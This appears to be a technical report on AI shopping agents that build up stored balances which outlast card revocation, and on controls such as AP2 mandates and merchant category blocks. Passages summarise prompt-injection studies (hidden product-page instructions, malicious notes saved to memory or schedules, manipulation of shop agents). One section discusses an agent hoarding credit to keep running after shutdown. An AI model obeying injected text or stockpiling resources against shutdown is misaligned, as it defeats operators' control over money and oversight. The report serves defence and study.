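Here *O* is the opening balance, *U* the top-ups and *K* the credits, including refunds and promotions. *S* is spending from the balance, *P* the payouts and other transfers out, and *X* the expired value. All six amounts cover the period from the opening balance to *T*. For a seller account, *K* also includes sale proceeds after fees and refunds to customers.

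The residual balance *R* adds up every account to which the agent still holds a working platform credential:

*R*(*T*) = *B*₁(*T*) + *B*₂(*T*) + … + *B*ₙ(*T*)

An account stops counting toward an agent's residual balance when the agent loses its last working credential for that account. If an agent has $300 at one store and $70 at another, its residual balance is $370. Ending its access to the first account reduces this to $70, although the first store still holds the $300.

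Assuming no account has a negative balance, *R* reaches zero only when every account is empty or out of the agent's reach. Cancelling the card doesn't empty the accounts or block the agent's access to them. It stops one source of top-ups, but *K* can still grow if the agent returns goods or earns credits.

The agent can bring the residual balance to zero by spending everything, and the operator has then lost the money unless the purchases were useful. Because a zero balance doesn't always mean a full recovery, an operator should record the balance before and after the shutdown.

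### How $1,290 builds up under a $200 daily cap

Suppose the operator gives an agent a card that works only at one marketplace and has a cap of $200 a day. The marketplace account starts empty. Each day for 30 days, the agent uses the card to buy $120 of goods and add $40 of stored value to the account. Every charge passes the payee check, and the daily total of $160 is under the cap.

The agent then returns some goods and receives $90 in refund credit. It hasn't spent any of the stored value, and none has expired or otherwise left the account. The operator cancels the card.

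| Point in time | Total charged to the card | Goods bought | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 1 | $160 | $120 | $40 |
| End of day 10 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $400 |
| End of day 20 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $800 |
| End of day 30 | $4,800 | $3,600 | $1,200 |
| After the refund credit | $4,800 | $3,600, less $90 returned | $1,290 |

The formula gives $0 + $1,200 + $90 − $0 − $0 − $0 = $1,290. The agent is still logged in, so its residual balance is also $1,290.

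The operator could come close to this figure by comparing the card statement with the orders. The marketplace charged $4,800 and supplied $3,600 of goods, which leaves $1,200 unexplained. The comparison would miss the $90 of refund credit, which never appears on the card statement.

The cap fails because it limits the amount paid each day, while the stored balance carries over. At midnight, the agent gets a new $200 allowance, and the previous day's $40 is still in its marketplace balance.

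If *c* is the daily cap, *g* the daily spending on goods and *s* the value stored each day, the payments pass whenever *g* + *s* ≤ *c*. After *n* days, the top-ups add up to a balance of *ns*. The cap limits *s* but not *n*, so the balance can grow for as long as the card works. The table leaves out the $90 refund credit.

| Goods bought per day | Stored value added per day | Balance after 30 days | Balance after 90 days |
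|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $40 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| $120 | $80 | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| $0 | $200 | $6,000 | $18,000 |

A lower cap slows the growth of the stored balance. If the operator reduced it to $120, the agent could still buy $80 of goods and store $40. To leave nothing to store, the operator would have to know exactly how much the agent should spend on goods each day, and even then the card rule wouldn't prevent the agent from storing that money instead.

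A monthly cap has the same problem over a longer period. AP2's budget constraint works better because it limits the total paid under a mandate, including all top-ups, and doesn't reset. But in this example, the budget has to be at least $3,600 to cover the goods, and an agent could spend all of it on top-ups. Limiting how much value is stored at any one time would require a cap on the marketplace account's balance.

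The daily cap also doesn't apply to the balance, so the agent could spend all $1,290 on one order, more than six times what the card allowed in a day. If the operator can take only one action immediately, ending the agent's marketplace access would protect more money than freezing the card, which puts at most $200 at risk for each day it remains active.

### If the operator owns the account

In the simplest case, the operator opened the marketplace account and gave the agent a login. At noon, the operator changes the password, logs out every device and removes any keys or connected applications. If these changes take effect immediately, the agent's residual balance falls from $1,290 to zero.

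The marketplace still holds the $1,290, so the operator can use it for future orders, unlike money the agent has already spent. Turning it back into cash may be harder, since many store balances have no payout option.

If the marketplace accepts existing access tokens for another hour, the residual balance may stay at $1,290 until one o'clock, which is long enough for an agent to place an order. The operator should therefore check the order history again after the last token expires and cancel any order that the marketplace hasn't shipped.

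### If the agent opened the account

An agent may have opened the marketplace account itself because a purchase required one. If it used a company email address, the operator can probably reset the password through that mailbox and remove the agent's access. The result is then much the same as if the operator had opened the account.

The operator is much worse off if the agent used a mailbox that the operator can't open. The operator paid for all $1,200 of top-ups but can't log in, see the refund credit or remove a key. Unless the operator finds a working login in the agent's files, only the marketplace can end the agent's access, and the residual balance remains $1,290 until it does.

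It may be unclear who owns an account that the agent opened. The agent might have entered the company's name, an employee's name or invented details, and the marketplace's terms may not cover registration by software. Identity checks make such confusion less likely at payment wallets, but an ordinary shop may ask only for an email address. Operators can avoid much of this uncertainty by opening accounts themselves before the agent starts work.

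### If the value has already moved

Suppose the marketplace allows transfers, and the agent moves $800 to a second account before the operator shuts it down. The first account now holds $490. If the operator ends access to only the first account and the agent can still log in to the second, a residual balance of $800 remains.

If the second account belongs to someone else and the agent can't access it, the $800 isn't part of the agent's residual balance, but the operator has still lost control of the money.

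An unredeemed gift card falls between these cases because it may not belong to any account yet. If the agent has bought an $800 gift card and kept the code, the operator should treat the code as an account with an $800 balance. That $800 counts toward the residual balance until someone redeems the code into an account the agent can't use, the value expires, or the issuer cancels the code.

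## Evidence of misuse by people and by AI agents

The account page would look the same whether the $1,290 balance built up innocently or through misuse. The agent may innocently have added money whenever the marketplace suggested it and accepted store credit for its returns. An outsider could also have tricked the agent into storing the money, or the agent could have put it aside to keep itself running after a shutdown.

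Employees have spent their employers' money with cards for much longer than agents have, and auditors have checked their purchases in detail.

### Federal purchase cards

US federal agencies give employees purchase cards to buy small items without going through a procurement office. Hatch (2019) reports in *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* that spending on these cards grew from $527 million in fiscal year 1993 to $19.5 billion in 2011, when 278,000 employees held one. Each cardholder has an approving official, who either authorises purchases in advance or checks the monthly statement and receipts. An operator who reviews an agent's card statement does much the same job.

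The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tested how well this system worked. For its report *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), GAO drew two random samples of 96 transactions each from the year ending June 2006, one from more than 16 million purchases over $50 and the other from more than 600,000 purchases over $2,500.

The auditors asked agencies to show that someone other than the cardholder had approved each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. For the larger purchases, they also looked for competing price quotes or a reason for not having any. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

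| Problem | Purchases over $50 | Purchases over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No proper authorisation | 15% (8–23%) | 35% (26–45%) |
| No independent receipt | 34% (25–44%) | 30% (21–39%) |
| At least one of these | 41% (31–51%) | 48% (38–58%) |

The first two figures for purchases over $50 add up to 49%, so about 8% of these purchases must have had both problems.

The General Services Administration, which manages the card programme, objected to GAO's use of a "failure rate". It argued that some purchases don't need prior approval or a second person to receive them, and that GAO had counted appropriate purchases as failures. GAO replied that without authorisation an agency can't be sure a purchase was legitimate. The 41% is a good measure of how often agencies lacked evidence of a basic check, but not of how much money they lost. GAO did not estimate the total amount of fraud.

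GAO also searched the card data for suspicious purchases and investigated some of them. A Forest Service employee wrote about 180 convenience checks, which draw on a purchase card account, to a partner who shared the employee's bank account. The employee took more than $642,000 over six years, and the agency found out only after a whistleblower came forward. At the Department of the Interior, another employee took more than 100 cash advances totaling over $24,000. Both employees turned a purchase card into money they could spend anywhere, much as an agent could by loading a wallet that allows payouts.

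Reviewers also missed small thefts. For 15 months, a postmaster used a government card to pay two dating sites. These were the only charges on the monthly statements, yet the Postal Service authorised and paid every one.

Neither of GAO's two tables of cases includes a case involving gift cards. *Government Charge Cards Still Being Abused*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), mentions a congressional hearing that found employees using government cards to buy gift cards, but it gives little idea of how common this was.

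### Later audits and cards that stayed open

However, a later review, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases, though it still found problems with the documentation.

The inspectors general of 20 agencies reached a similar conclusion after examining about 1,200 purchases from the six months to March 2017. According to FEDweek's *IG council calls for tighter controls over purchase cards*, 501 of the purchases, or about 42%, did not comply with the rules, but the inspectors found no evidence of fraud. They had picked purchases that looked risky, so the 42% doesn't apply to purchase cards in general.

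These audits suggest that people break purchasing rules or lose the paperwork far more often than they steal. But theft and personal spending still occur. *DOE officials misusing government credit cards for personal expenses* (Marshall, 2025) describes an audit that found Energy Department officials had used travel cards for groceries and cash advances. Supervisors often failed to act even after someone had flagged the problem.

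The closest human parallel to late revocation comes from the US tax service. Its inspector general, TIGTA (2013), looked at 387 purchase cards that belonged to departing employees. The service had failed to close 98% of them (about 379) before the employees left, and it had no policy for cancelling cards in time. TIGTA warned that this could lead to misuse, but the 98% figure is not evidence that anyone used a card after leaving.

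### Gift-card fraud

Gift cards appear much more often in the scam reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects from the public. In the FTC's *Scammers prefer gift cards, but not just any card will do* (2021), about one in four people who reported losing money to fraud had lost it through gift cards.

People reported losing about $16 billion to all types of fraud in 2025, according to the FTC, a record and about 25% more than in 2024. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that bank payments accounted for the largest losses, followed by cryptocurrency, while people named credit cards most often. An FTC official attributed part of the increase to a sharp rise in losses of $100,000 or more. A scammer would need a great many gift cards to collect that much, so ranking payment methods by dollars lost probably understates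 how often scammers use gift cards.

These figures mostly describe scam victims rather than dishonest employees. They give operators a reason to worry about manipulation, because a scammer who can persuade a person to buy a gift card and read out the code might also persuade an agent with a payment card to do so.

### What carries over from people to agents

After-the-fact review seems likely to be weak for AI agents' spending too. A reviewer who approves 15 months of dating-site charges would probably also miss a $40 top-up at an approved marketplace, which looks much more ordinary.

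Having someone other than the buyer confirm receipt is even harder to arrange for stored value than for goods. A warehouse worker can confirm that a drill an agent bought has arrived, but when the agent adds $90 to a store account, there is no delivery to check, and the agent may be the only one who ever opens the account page.

Employees' motives for misuse apply less well to AI agents. GAO's *Auditing and Investigating the Internal Control of Government Purchase Card Programs* (2003) calls a purchase fraudulent if it is unauthorised and meant for personal use or gain. It calls a purchase "improper" if it is meant for the government but breaks its rules. An agent has no personal finances, so "improper" is usually the better description of its mistakes. For example, an agent that loads $500 of API credit when its instructions allow only $100 may still be buying the credit for its assigned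 task.

Punishments designed for people don't work on AI agents either. The Forest Service employee received a 21-month prison sentence and had to repay the money. An agent has no salary from which an operator could recover money, and the threat of prison gives a language model no obvious reason to avoid misusing funds.

The audit percentages can't serve as estimates for agents. Agents' software can record every purchase automatically, so missing paperwork may be less common. But a company may run hundreds of copies of the same model, and a trick that works on one copy may work on most of them. Many copies could therefore make the same mistake on the same day, which is unlikely among 300,000 human cardholders.

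### Balances from ordinary use

The evidence that ordinary use leaves credit behind comes mainly from platforms' billing rules. For example, OpenAI puts new API accounts on prepaid billing, and card rules let shops refund some purchases as store credit. A balance can therefore arise without bad intent, but these rules don't show how often agents leave one behind.

An operator can still estimate the stored balance. Suppose a wallet loads an amount *L* whenever the balance falls to a threshold *t*, and the agent spends at a steady rate. The balance then moves between *t* and *t* + *L* and averages *t* + *L*/2. With the $10 threshold and $50 loads from Visa's example, the average is $35 and the maximum is $60. An operator who shut down 20 such agents without warning would expect to find about $700 in their accounts.

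So a leftover balance is weak evidence of misbehaviour. But if a wallet with these settings held $400, the operator would need to look for refunds, manual top-ups or signs of manipulation, because automatic loads alone couldn't have produced that balance.

### Persuading a shop's agent to move a balance

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested manipulation of agents that work for a shop rather than for a customer. The shop's agent can look up orders, issue credits and change account details with 33 software tools, but a written policy forbids certain actions.

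A second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, plays a customer who wants one of these forbidden actions. It can't see the policy or the shop agent's instructions. When the agent refuses, the customer tries another approach, such as stressing urgency or claiming that another employee has already agreed.

In one scenario, the customer asks for a refund onto a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which the policy forbids without prior approval. A matching test asks for the refund onto a gift card already in the account, which the policy allows. The researchers use such pairs to check that an agent isn't safe only because it refuses everything.

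They wrote 17 attack scenarios and used software to vary the names, orders and amounts, which gave 153 attack tasks in the basic set. They also built a longer version, in which the customer first makes a legitimate, unrelated request. In one example, the customer asks the agent to register someone to collect an order, then asks it to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address. Mistral Large 3 completed both requests, although the policy prohibited the second.

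| Shop agent's model | Failure rate, attack alone | Failure rate, attack after a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| Average | 39.3% | 56.3% |

These rates overstate how often the agents did something forbidden. After the attack, the simulated customer asks for a permitted solution if one exists, and the agent also fails the test if it doesn't provide it. For example, an agent that refused the gift card but then wouldn't put the refund on the customer's existing card would fail.

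Even so, the comparison between attacks is informative because the same failure rule applied to all of them. The average failure rate was about 20% when the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared story or tactics, and roughly twice that with the prepared attacks.

The earlier request itself also seems to make agents fail more often. Hashemi Rad and colleagues considered whether longer conversations might explain the effect, but in a test of two models, agents failed 39.9% of the time in conversations of about the same length without an unrelated request, compared with 57.2% with one. Sending GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the full policy again before the attack made almost no difference. The researchers think the first request builds trust. Alternatively, completing one task successfully may make the model more inclined to complete the next.

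They also tried two programs that check each proposed change before the shop's system carries it out. One uses fixed rules and the other a language model. The average failure rate for the basic attacks fell to about 31% with the fixed rules and 30% with the language model, so many attacks still got through.

The experiment used fictional customers in a single retail setting, so the rates don't predict losses at a real shop. But it suggests that an operator could revoke its own agent's access to a store account and still lose the balance if someone persuaded the shop's support agent to reissue it elsewhere.

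### Instructions that remain after an attack

An attacker may not need to stay in contact with an agent. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and some run tasks on a regular schedule. If an agent copies a malicious instruction from an email into its notes or schedule, it may follow that instruction long after the email is gone.

Xu, Wang and colleagues call this a carryover attack in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026). They tested five models on 101 attack tasks in 12 settings, including email, banking and code review. In 35 tasks, the attack succeeded only if the agent acted on the malicious text immediately. In another 30, the agent had to schedule an action and carry it out later. The remaining 36 used the agent's long-term memory, which its software loads at the start of every session.

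The overall success rate ranged from 11.9% for GPT-5.4 to 63.4% for Qwen3-235B. The table shows how often the agents saved the malicious instruction and how often they followed it in the last of five later sessions. Each percentage is a share of all tasks in its category, including those where the agent saved nothing.

| Model | Saved to schedule | Followed in session 5 | Saved to memory | Followed in session 5 |
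|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Once an agent had saved an instruction, it usually kept following it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks don't weaken over five sessions. This is broadly right, although the success rate of scheduled attacks on Gemini fell from 56.7% in the first session to 50% in the third, a difference of two tasks. The results for the safest model rest on very few cases, since 3.3% of 30 tasks is one task.

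The researchers then told three of the models that they could inspect and edit their saved notes and question anything suspicious. None of the agents voluntarily changed or deleted an entry in later sessions. Telling them to treat saved notes with caution worked better for two models, mostly because they saved fewer malicious instructions. But it raised the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen from 52.8% to 72.2%.

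These attacks aimed to cause harms such as sending private data to an outsider. The study didn't test purchases from a stored balance, but the same mechanism could plausibly cause them. The software in the study wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day. If a saved instruction made the agent spend $5 from its marketplace account each time, the agent would use up the $1,290 in a little over five days, even if the card were cancelled.

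An operator investigating a strange balance should check the agent's saved notes and scheduled tasks as well as its recent conversations, because the malicious text may have entered weeks earlier.

### Product descriptions that steer a purchase

A seller can also influence an agent through the text on a product page. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this in *Whispers of Wealth* on a shopping system they built to follow AP2. The system used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the shopper always asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

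In ten trials with normal product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's request.

In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' stored data. The system exposed the data in two trials and partly attempted to access it in three others.

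The samples are small. Using a standard 95% interval, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and two out of ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model. The study is good evidence that this AP2 system was vulnerable, but it can't give a reliable success rate for current systems.

The attack left AP2's signatures intact. They can prove that a user or agent signed for a certain product at a certain price, but not why the agent recommended it. Debi and colleagues tested the process with the user present to approve the purchase, so an attentive shopper could still have rejected the wrong shoes. An agent working alone under an open mandate would not have that check.

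The researchers didn't try to make the agent buy stored value. If they had hidden the instruction in the description of a gift card from a seller on the allowlist, the payee rule would not have stopped the purchase. The risk is greater at a marketplace, where one allowlist entry can admit several hundred sellers, each of whom writes product descriptions that the agent will read.

### The argument that agents would keep resources

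The theory that an agent might save money for its own use predates language models. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. In his example, a robot designed only to play chess has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't win games once it is off, and to seek more computing power, because that would help it play better.

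For a shopping agent, the argument has a few steps:

1. The agent has a task that it hasn't finished.
2. It can't finish the task after a shutdown.
3. A stored balance could pay for something that lets it continue, such as model calls or a server.
4. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to build up a balance and keep access to it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They considered agents that always choose the best plan for a given reward function, which assigns a value to every situation. They proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favour choices that keep more options open.

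In a simplified example, an agent with $100 of credit can either shut down or continue and choose one of three final purchases. If the values of these four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require the agent to continue, so continuing is best for 75% of the possible reward functions. With *n* possible purchases, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

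One objection is that real goals aren't random, because developers train agents to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. Suppose that after training, 90% of agents prefer to shut down when the operator asks, and the other 10% have random goals. The share that would prefer to continue then falls from 75% to 7.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on what training does to an agent's goals.

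The result also depends on how many outcomes each path offers. If the agent could wind down in three ways, perhaps by returning the credit, placing one last useful order or handing the account to a colleague, each path would have three outcomes and there would be no bias towards continuing.

A more basic objection is that language models aren't perfect planners. They learn patterns of behaviour in training, and an agent may never consider how a store balance could help it after a shutdown. The theorem describes what an ideal agent would do, so it can't be used to predict how often a particular model will do the same.

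Defenders of the argument can reply that an agent can work out that its task requires money without planning perfectly. This seems right for long tasks with obvious running costs. An agent that manages a website for a year might sensibly buy server credit in advance, which could let it keep operating after its card stops working, even if its plans never take shutdown into account.

The argument applies mainly to cloud and API credit, because store credit usually can't keep a program running. It doesn't show how likely an agent is to save money for itself.

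### How to tell the causes apart

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than an account statement can. Researchers could give many copies of an agent the same purchasing task and tell only half of them that a shutdown is coming. Within each half, some copies would be able to spend the platform credit on computing time, and the others only on office supplies.

If agents stored more money only when they expected a shutdown and could use the credit to keep running, that would be evidence that they were saving for themselves. If they stored the same amount in every group, ordinary billing habits would be a better explanation. The researchers would have to keep malicious text out of the test and avoid telling the agents to finish the task at any cost, because agents told this might store money simply to follow instructions.

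In a real incident, the operator has no comparison group and would have to rely on records. A top-up suggests ordinary use if it follows a platform's low-balance warning, and manipulation if it follows an email containing instructions. An agent's written reasoning might mention shutdown, but that is only partial evidence, since a model's explanation doesn't always match the cause of its behaviour.

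An operator may also never notice that an agent has used a balance after revocation. Card records don't show this use, and an operator who believes the agent has stopped has little reason to check an old store account. If there are few public reports of such cases, that is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

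## Preventing stored balances: item checks, category blocks and account settings

Reviewers often miss improper purchases on card statements, so an operator may prefer to keep money out of stored balances. The card issuer can decline certain categories of charge, a person or program can check the basket before the agent pays, and the platform can restrict what its accounts hold.

### Category blocks

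With a category block, the issuer declines charges by merchant category code during authorisation, before any money moves. The codes to block are 6540, 4829, 6051 and 6012, which Visa's rules assign to wallet loads, money transfers and quasi-cash.

The operator can apply the block through Stripe's card settings or its live check. The card setting is safer because it still works if the operator's server responds too late. Stripe also lets the operator set category limits for a cardholder instead of a single card, which is useful if the agent can obtain new cards.

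Suppose an agent tries to load $50 each onto a wallet that many shops accept, an account with an AI provider, and a department store gift card. The category block stops the wallet load. The other two charges normally carry the seller's ordinary category code, so they go through, and $100 of the $150 still becomes stored value.

The block also stops some legitimate payments, such as those for foreign currency (6051) and bank services (6012), which a travel or finance agent may need. The operator can make an exception for a named bank. If the issuer shows the transaction type, declining Account Funding Transactions is more precise, because businesses shouldn't use them to sell goods. Most shopping agents rarely need any of the four codes, so the block is a sensible default.

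Stripe's other checks help less with stored value. Its risk score estimates the likelihood of fraud, and a top-up with the correct address and security code would probably look safe. A check for unusually frequent payments could catch ten top-ups in an hour but not a daily $40 top-up.

### An item list in AP2

To tell a drill from a gift card at the same shop, someone has to look at the basket. AP2 uses a separate mandate for this. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* describes its contents, and the process has four steps when the user is absent:

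1. The operator signs an open checkout mandate, which can list allowed merchants and items.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate containing the merchant's record and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the operator's list and accepts or rejects the order.

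Each entry in the list gives a quantity and the product IDs that would satisfy it. Let *q* be the total quantity on the list and *b* the number of items in the basket. Let *m* be the largest number of basket items that the merchant can match to entries without using an item twice or exceeding an entry's quantity. The basket passes only if *m* = *q* = *b*.

For example, an operator allows one drill, either model A or model B, and two boxes of screws, so *q* = 3.

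| Basket | Items in basket (*b*) | Items matched (*m*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill A, two boxes of screws | 3 | 3 | Accepted |
| Drill A, two boxes of screws, gift card | 4 | 3 | Rejected |
| Gift card, two boxes of screws | 3 | 2 | Rejected |
| Drill A, drill B, one box of screws | 3 | 2 | Rejected |

The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to recognise the gift card as stored value. The merchant rejects it because its ID isn't on the list.

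However, the operator has to know the product IDs in advance. That works for an agent that restocks a warehouse from a fixed catalogue, but not for one that has to find a cheap replacement for a broken printer. AP2 defines no constraint for item types, so an operator can't use the standard list to allow everything except stored value.

AP2 lets companies add such a constraint themselves if they give it a unique name, a data format and a rule for evaluating it. But it leaves the contents of the checkout record to other standards, so merchants would also have to label their stored-value products in a way the rule could use.

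A list also can't cover several checkouts. If one merchant has the drill and another has the screws, the operator has to sign a separate mandate for each order. AP2 may add support for split orders later, but its designers would first need a way to prevent duplicate orders.

### Who checks the basket

AP2 makes the merchant responsible for checking the items, so the seller of a gift card decides whether the operator allowed it. The credential provider and the card network check the payment mandate instead. According to AP2, that mandate contains the payee, the amount and a hash of the checkout, which doesn't reveal the items.

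A merchant that skips the item check makes a sale, and the payment mandate still looks valid. AP2's dispute procedure repeats the merchant's check on the signed records, so the operator would have good evidence afterwards, but the agent may have spent the gift card by then.

An operator could ask its credential provider to require the signed checkout before releasing a payment credential. The provider would hash the checkout and compare the result with the hash in the payment mandate, which would stop an agent from substituting a harmless basket. AP2 has no automatic way for a provider to fetch the checkout yet, so the agent or merchant would have to send it.

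The operator should also link the two mandates when signing them, using AP2's optional constraint that ties a payment mandate to one open checkout mandate. Without this constraint, an agent with a strict item list for one task and a loose list for another might spend the first task's money on items that only the second list allows.

### When the label is wrong or unclear

An item check works only if the merchant describes stored value truthfully and the checker recognises it. Signatures don't guarantee either condition. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping standard that works with AP2. Its *AP2 mandates* (2026) requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's full response and signature. The mandate's signature then also covers the merchant's, so neither side can change the basket unnoticed. But the signatures are still valid if the merchant describes a $50 voucher as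 a "workshop bundle".

A program can fail to recognise even an honest label. A search for "gift card" would miss "e-voucher", "account funds" and equivalent terms in other languages. It might also miss a drill that comes with a $20 voucher. A fixed list of product IDs avoids most of these problems, provided the operator knows what each listed product includes.

A check based on descriptions stops *d* × *r* of stored-value products, where *d* is the share that merchants label truthfully and *r* is the share of those labels that the checker recognises. If *d* is 95% and *r* is 90%, the check stops 85.5%. Of $1,200 in attempted top-ups, about $174 would get through on average.

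That average could mislead an operator whose agent uses one platform. The platform will probably use the same label every day, so a checker that misses the first $40 top-up will probably miss the next 29. The checker then stops either nearly all of the $1,200 or nearly none of it. An operator should test the checker with the labels each approved platform uses.

### Itemised card data and human approval

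Some merchants send product descriptions, quantities and prices with business card payments, but many don't. This data usually arrives with the final payment record, too late to stop the purchase, but it can help an operator find a gift card within days. Stripe's sample authorisation request contains the merchant, category and amount but not the items, so an operator would need to get those from somewhere else to check them before approving the payment.

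A person can approve the basket before payment. When the user is present, AP2 has them approve the finished checkout on a "trusted surface", a screen that can't depend on a language model. The model therefore can't mislabel a gift card there, although the merchant's own label may still be misleading.

A human reviewer can allow an unlisted printer and reject an unlisted voucher, but reviews take time. If an agent fills 40 baskets a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, someone spends 20 minutes a day on approvals. An item list could approve the routine baskets and leave perhaps four for a person, which would take two minutes. Those four orders would still have to wait if nobody was available.

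Neither method covers later changes to an order. If the shop refunds an approved drill as store credit, there is no new basket to review. The merchant's signed checkout can include its returns policy, as one of AP2's examples does, but that example gives only a 30-day return period, not where the refund goes. An operator could require the policy to include a commitment to refund the original card.

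### Analyses of AP2's signed mandates

*Beyond the Mandate*, by Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), is a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and scored them for five ways of deploying the protocol. Eight threats scored "high" in at least one deployment. The researchers found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

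In one high-scoring threat, an attacker plants misleading text that the agent reads before anyone signs. This attack works even if nobody can forge a signature, as the researchers assumed. The agent proposes the wrong purchase or limits, and the signatures then protect that mistake from later changes. An operator could therefore sign an allowlist that an attacker had already widened.

The threat scored 7.2 out of 10. The scoring method averages a general severity score of 8.3 with a score of 6.5 for risks specific to agents, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attack has been demonstrated only in tests. The score is a judgement of severity and doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

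Aviv and colleagues also found a weakness at marketplaces, where the mandate can name the marketplace while another seller supplies the item and sets the price. The payee check then passes, but the operator doesn't learn from it who the seller is, which can also happen with a card charge.

In an earlier analysis, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argued that AP2 didn't require verifiers to reject reused mandates or to check the intended merchant at the moment of payment. If an agent's software retried a $40 top-up, the account could receive $80.

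In their simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks. One that also checked the task, agent and merchant, and accepted each mandate only once, stopped all of them. This isn't surprising, because the attacks exploited the lack of those extra checks. The more useful finding is that the extra checks took only about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

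Lan and colleagues studied version 0.1 of AP2, and version 0.2 added defences against reusing mandates. For example, it forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule depends on the agent obeying it, so an operator should ask whether the credential provider also rejects repeated mandates.

### A crypto-wallet permission that outlasts its deadline

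Crypto wallets are a useful comparison because a wallet's signature can create a right to future payments. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who lets an agent pay a coffee merchant up to $25 in a digital dollar by Friday. The wallet signs a permit that shows the right merchant, amount and deadline.

But the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. Once someone submits it, the merchant has a $25 allowance that doesn't expire. Anyone who later steals the merchant's key can send that money to any address. A stored balance creates a similar problem, because a payment made before the deadline leaves value that someone can spend after the deadline.

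Under the paper's test, the signed object is safe only if every series of transfers its holder could make stays within the buyer's limits on payee, total amount and time. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, a safe object must fix who can receive the money, cap the total and stop working within the permitted period. The time limit must apply to the transfer itself.

They generated 2,130 wallet objects and ran almost 63,000 test programs against them. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program moved money outside the buyer's limits. Of these, 265 had passed two checks, one of the displayed details and expiry date and one against a list of allowed addresses. In one case, a program moved $285.09 to an attacker 30 days after the buyer's permission had ended.

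The researchers' checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted the 450 safe ones. They wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, so both may overlook the same problems. A separate automated tester found violations in 49 of the 56 unsafe objects in its sample and none in the objects Closure had accepted. The objects were artificial, so the results don't show how common such permits are among real agents.

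Closure wouldn't prevent a stored balance at an approved merchant. Its model of the buyer's permission includes the payee, the currency, the network, the total and the time period, but not the purpose. A $25 gift card from the coffee merchant would satisfy all these limits if the wallet paid for it with a properly restricted transfer. The study by You and colleagues doesn't cover card payments.

### Payee, amount, purpose and expiry

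The table applies the same test to AP2 version 0.2.

| Detail | What a mandate can fix | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The merchant must be on the operator's list | Which seller inside a marketplace supplies the item |
| Amount | A range for each payment and a total budget | How much of the payment becomes stored value |
| Purpose | The exact product IDs, if the operator lists them | What the agent buys, if the operator lists none |
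| Expiry | When the agent can use the mandate, if the operator sets an expiry time | How long the purchased value lasts |

The payee and amount are the best protected. AP2 requires both in every closed payment mandate, while the expiry field is optional. Protection of the purpose depends almost entirely on the item list.

Other researchers have found the same difficulty with purpose. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists weak links between payments and users' intentions as an open problem. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a payment can have an approved recipient, the right amount and a valid signature but still belong to an outdated plan.

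In their example, an agent must make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves one alternative recipient for each payment but allows only one change. The current plan changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment, and the system can't verify this before the payments are due. If the only limit is that changed payments total at most 12 units, a compromised agent can send 24 units to the wrong recipients. If the limit is one changed payment, it can misdirect only 16.

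An operator can apply this idea to top-ups. With a monthly allowance of $50, an agent could store $5 at each of ten platforms. If the operator also allows only one top-up a month, top-ups can create at most one new balance a month.

### Settings inside the platform account

Mandates and card rules apply when the agent pays. The platform can also apply rules when it adds money to an account or lets the agent use that money, and the issuer never sees some of these events.

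| Setting | What it prevents | What it misses | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator opens and owns the account | Balances that the operator can't reach | Top-ups to that account | Setup for each supplier |
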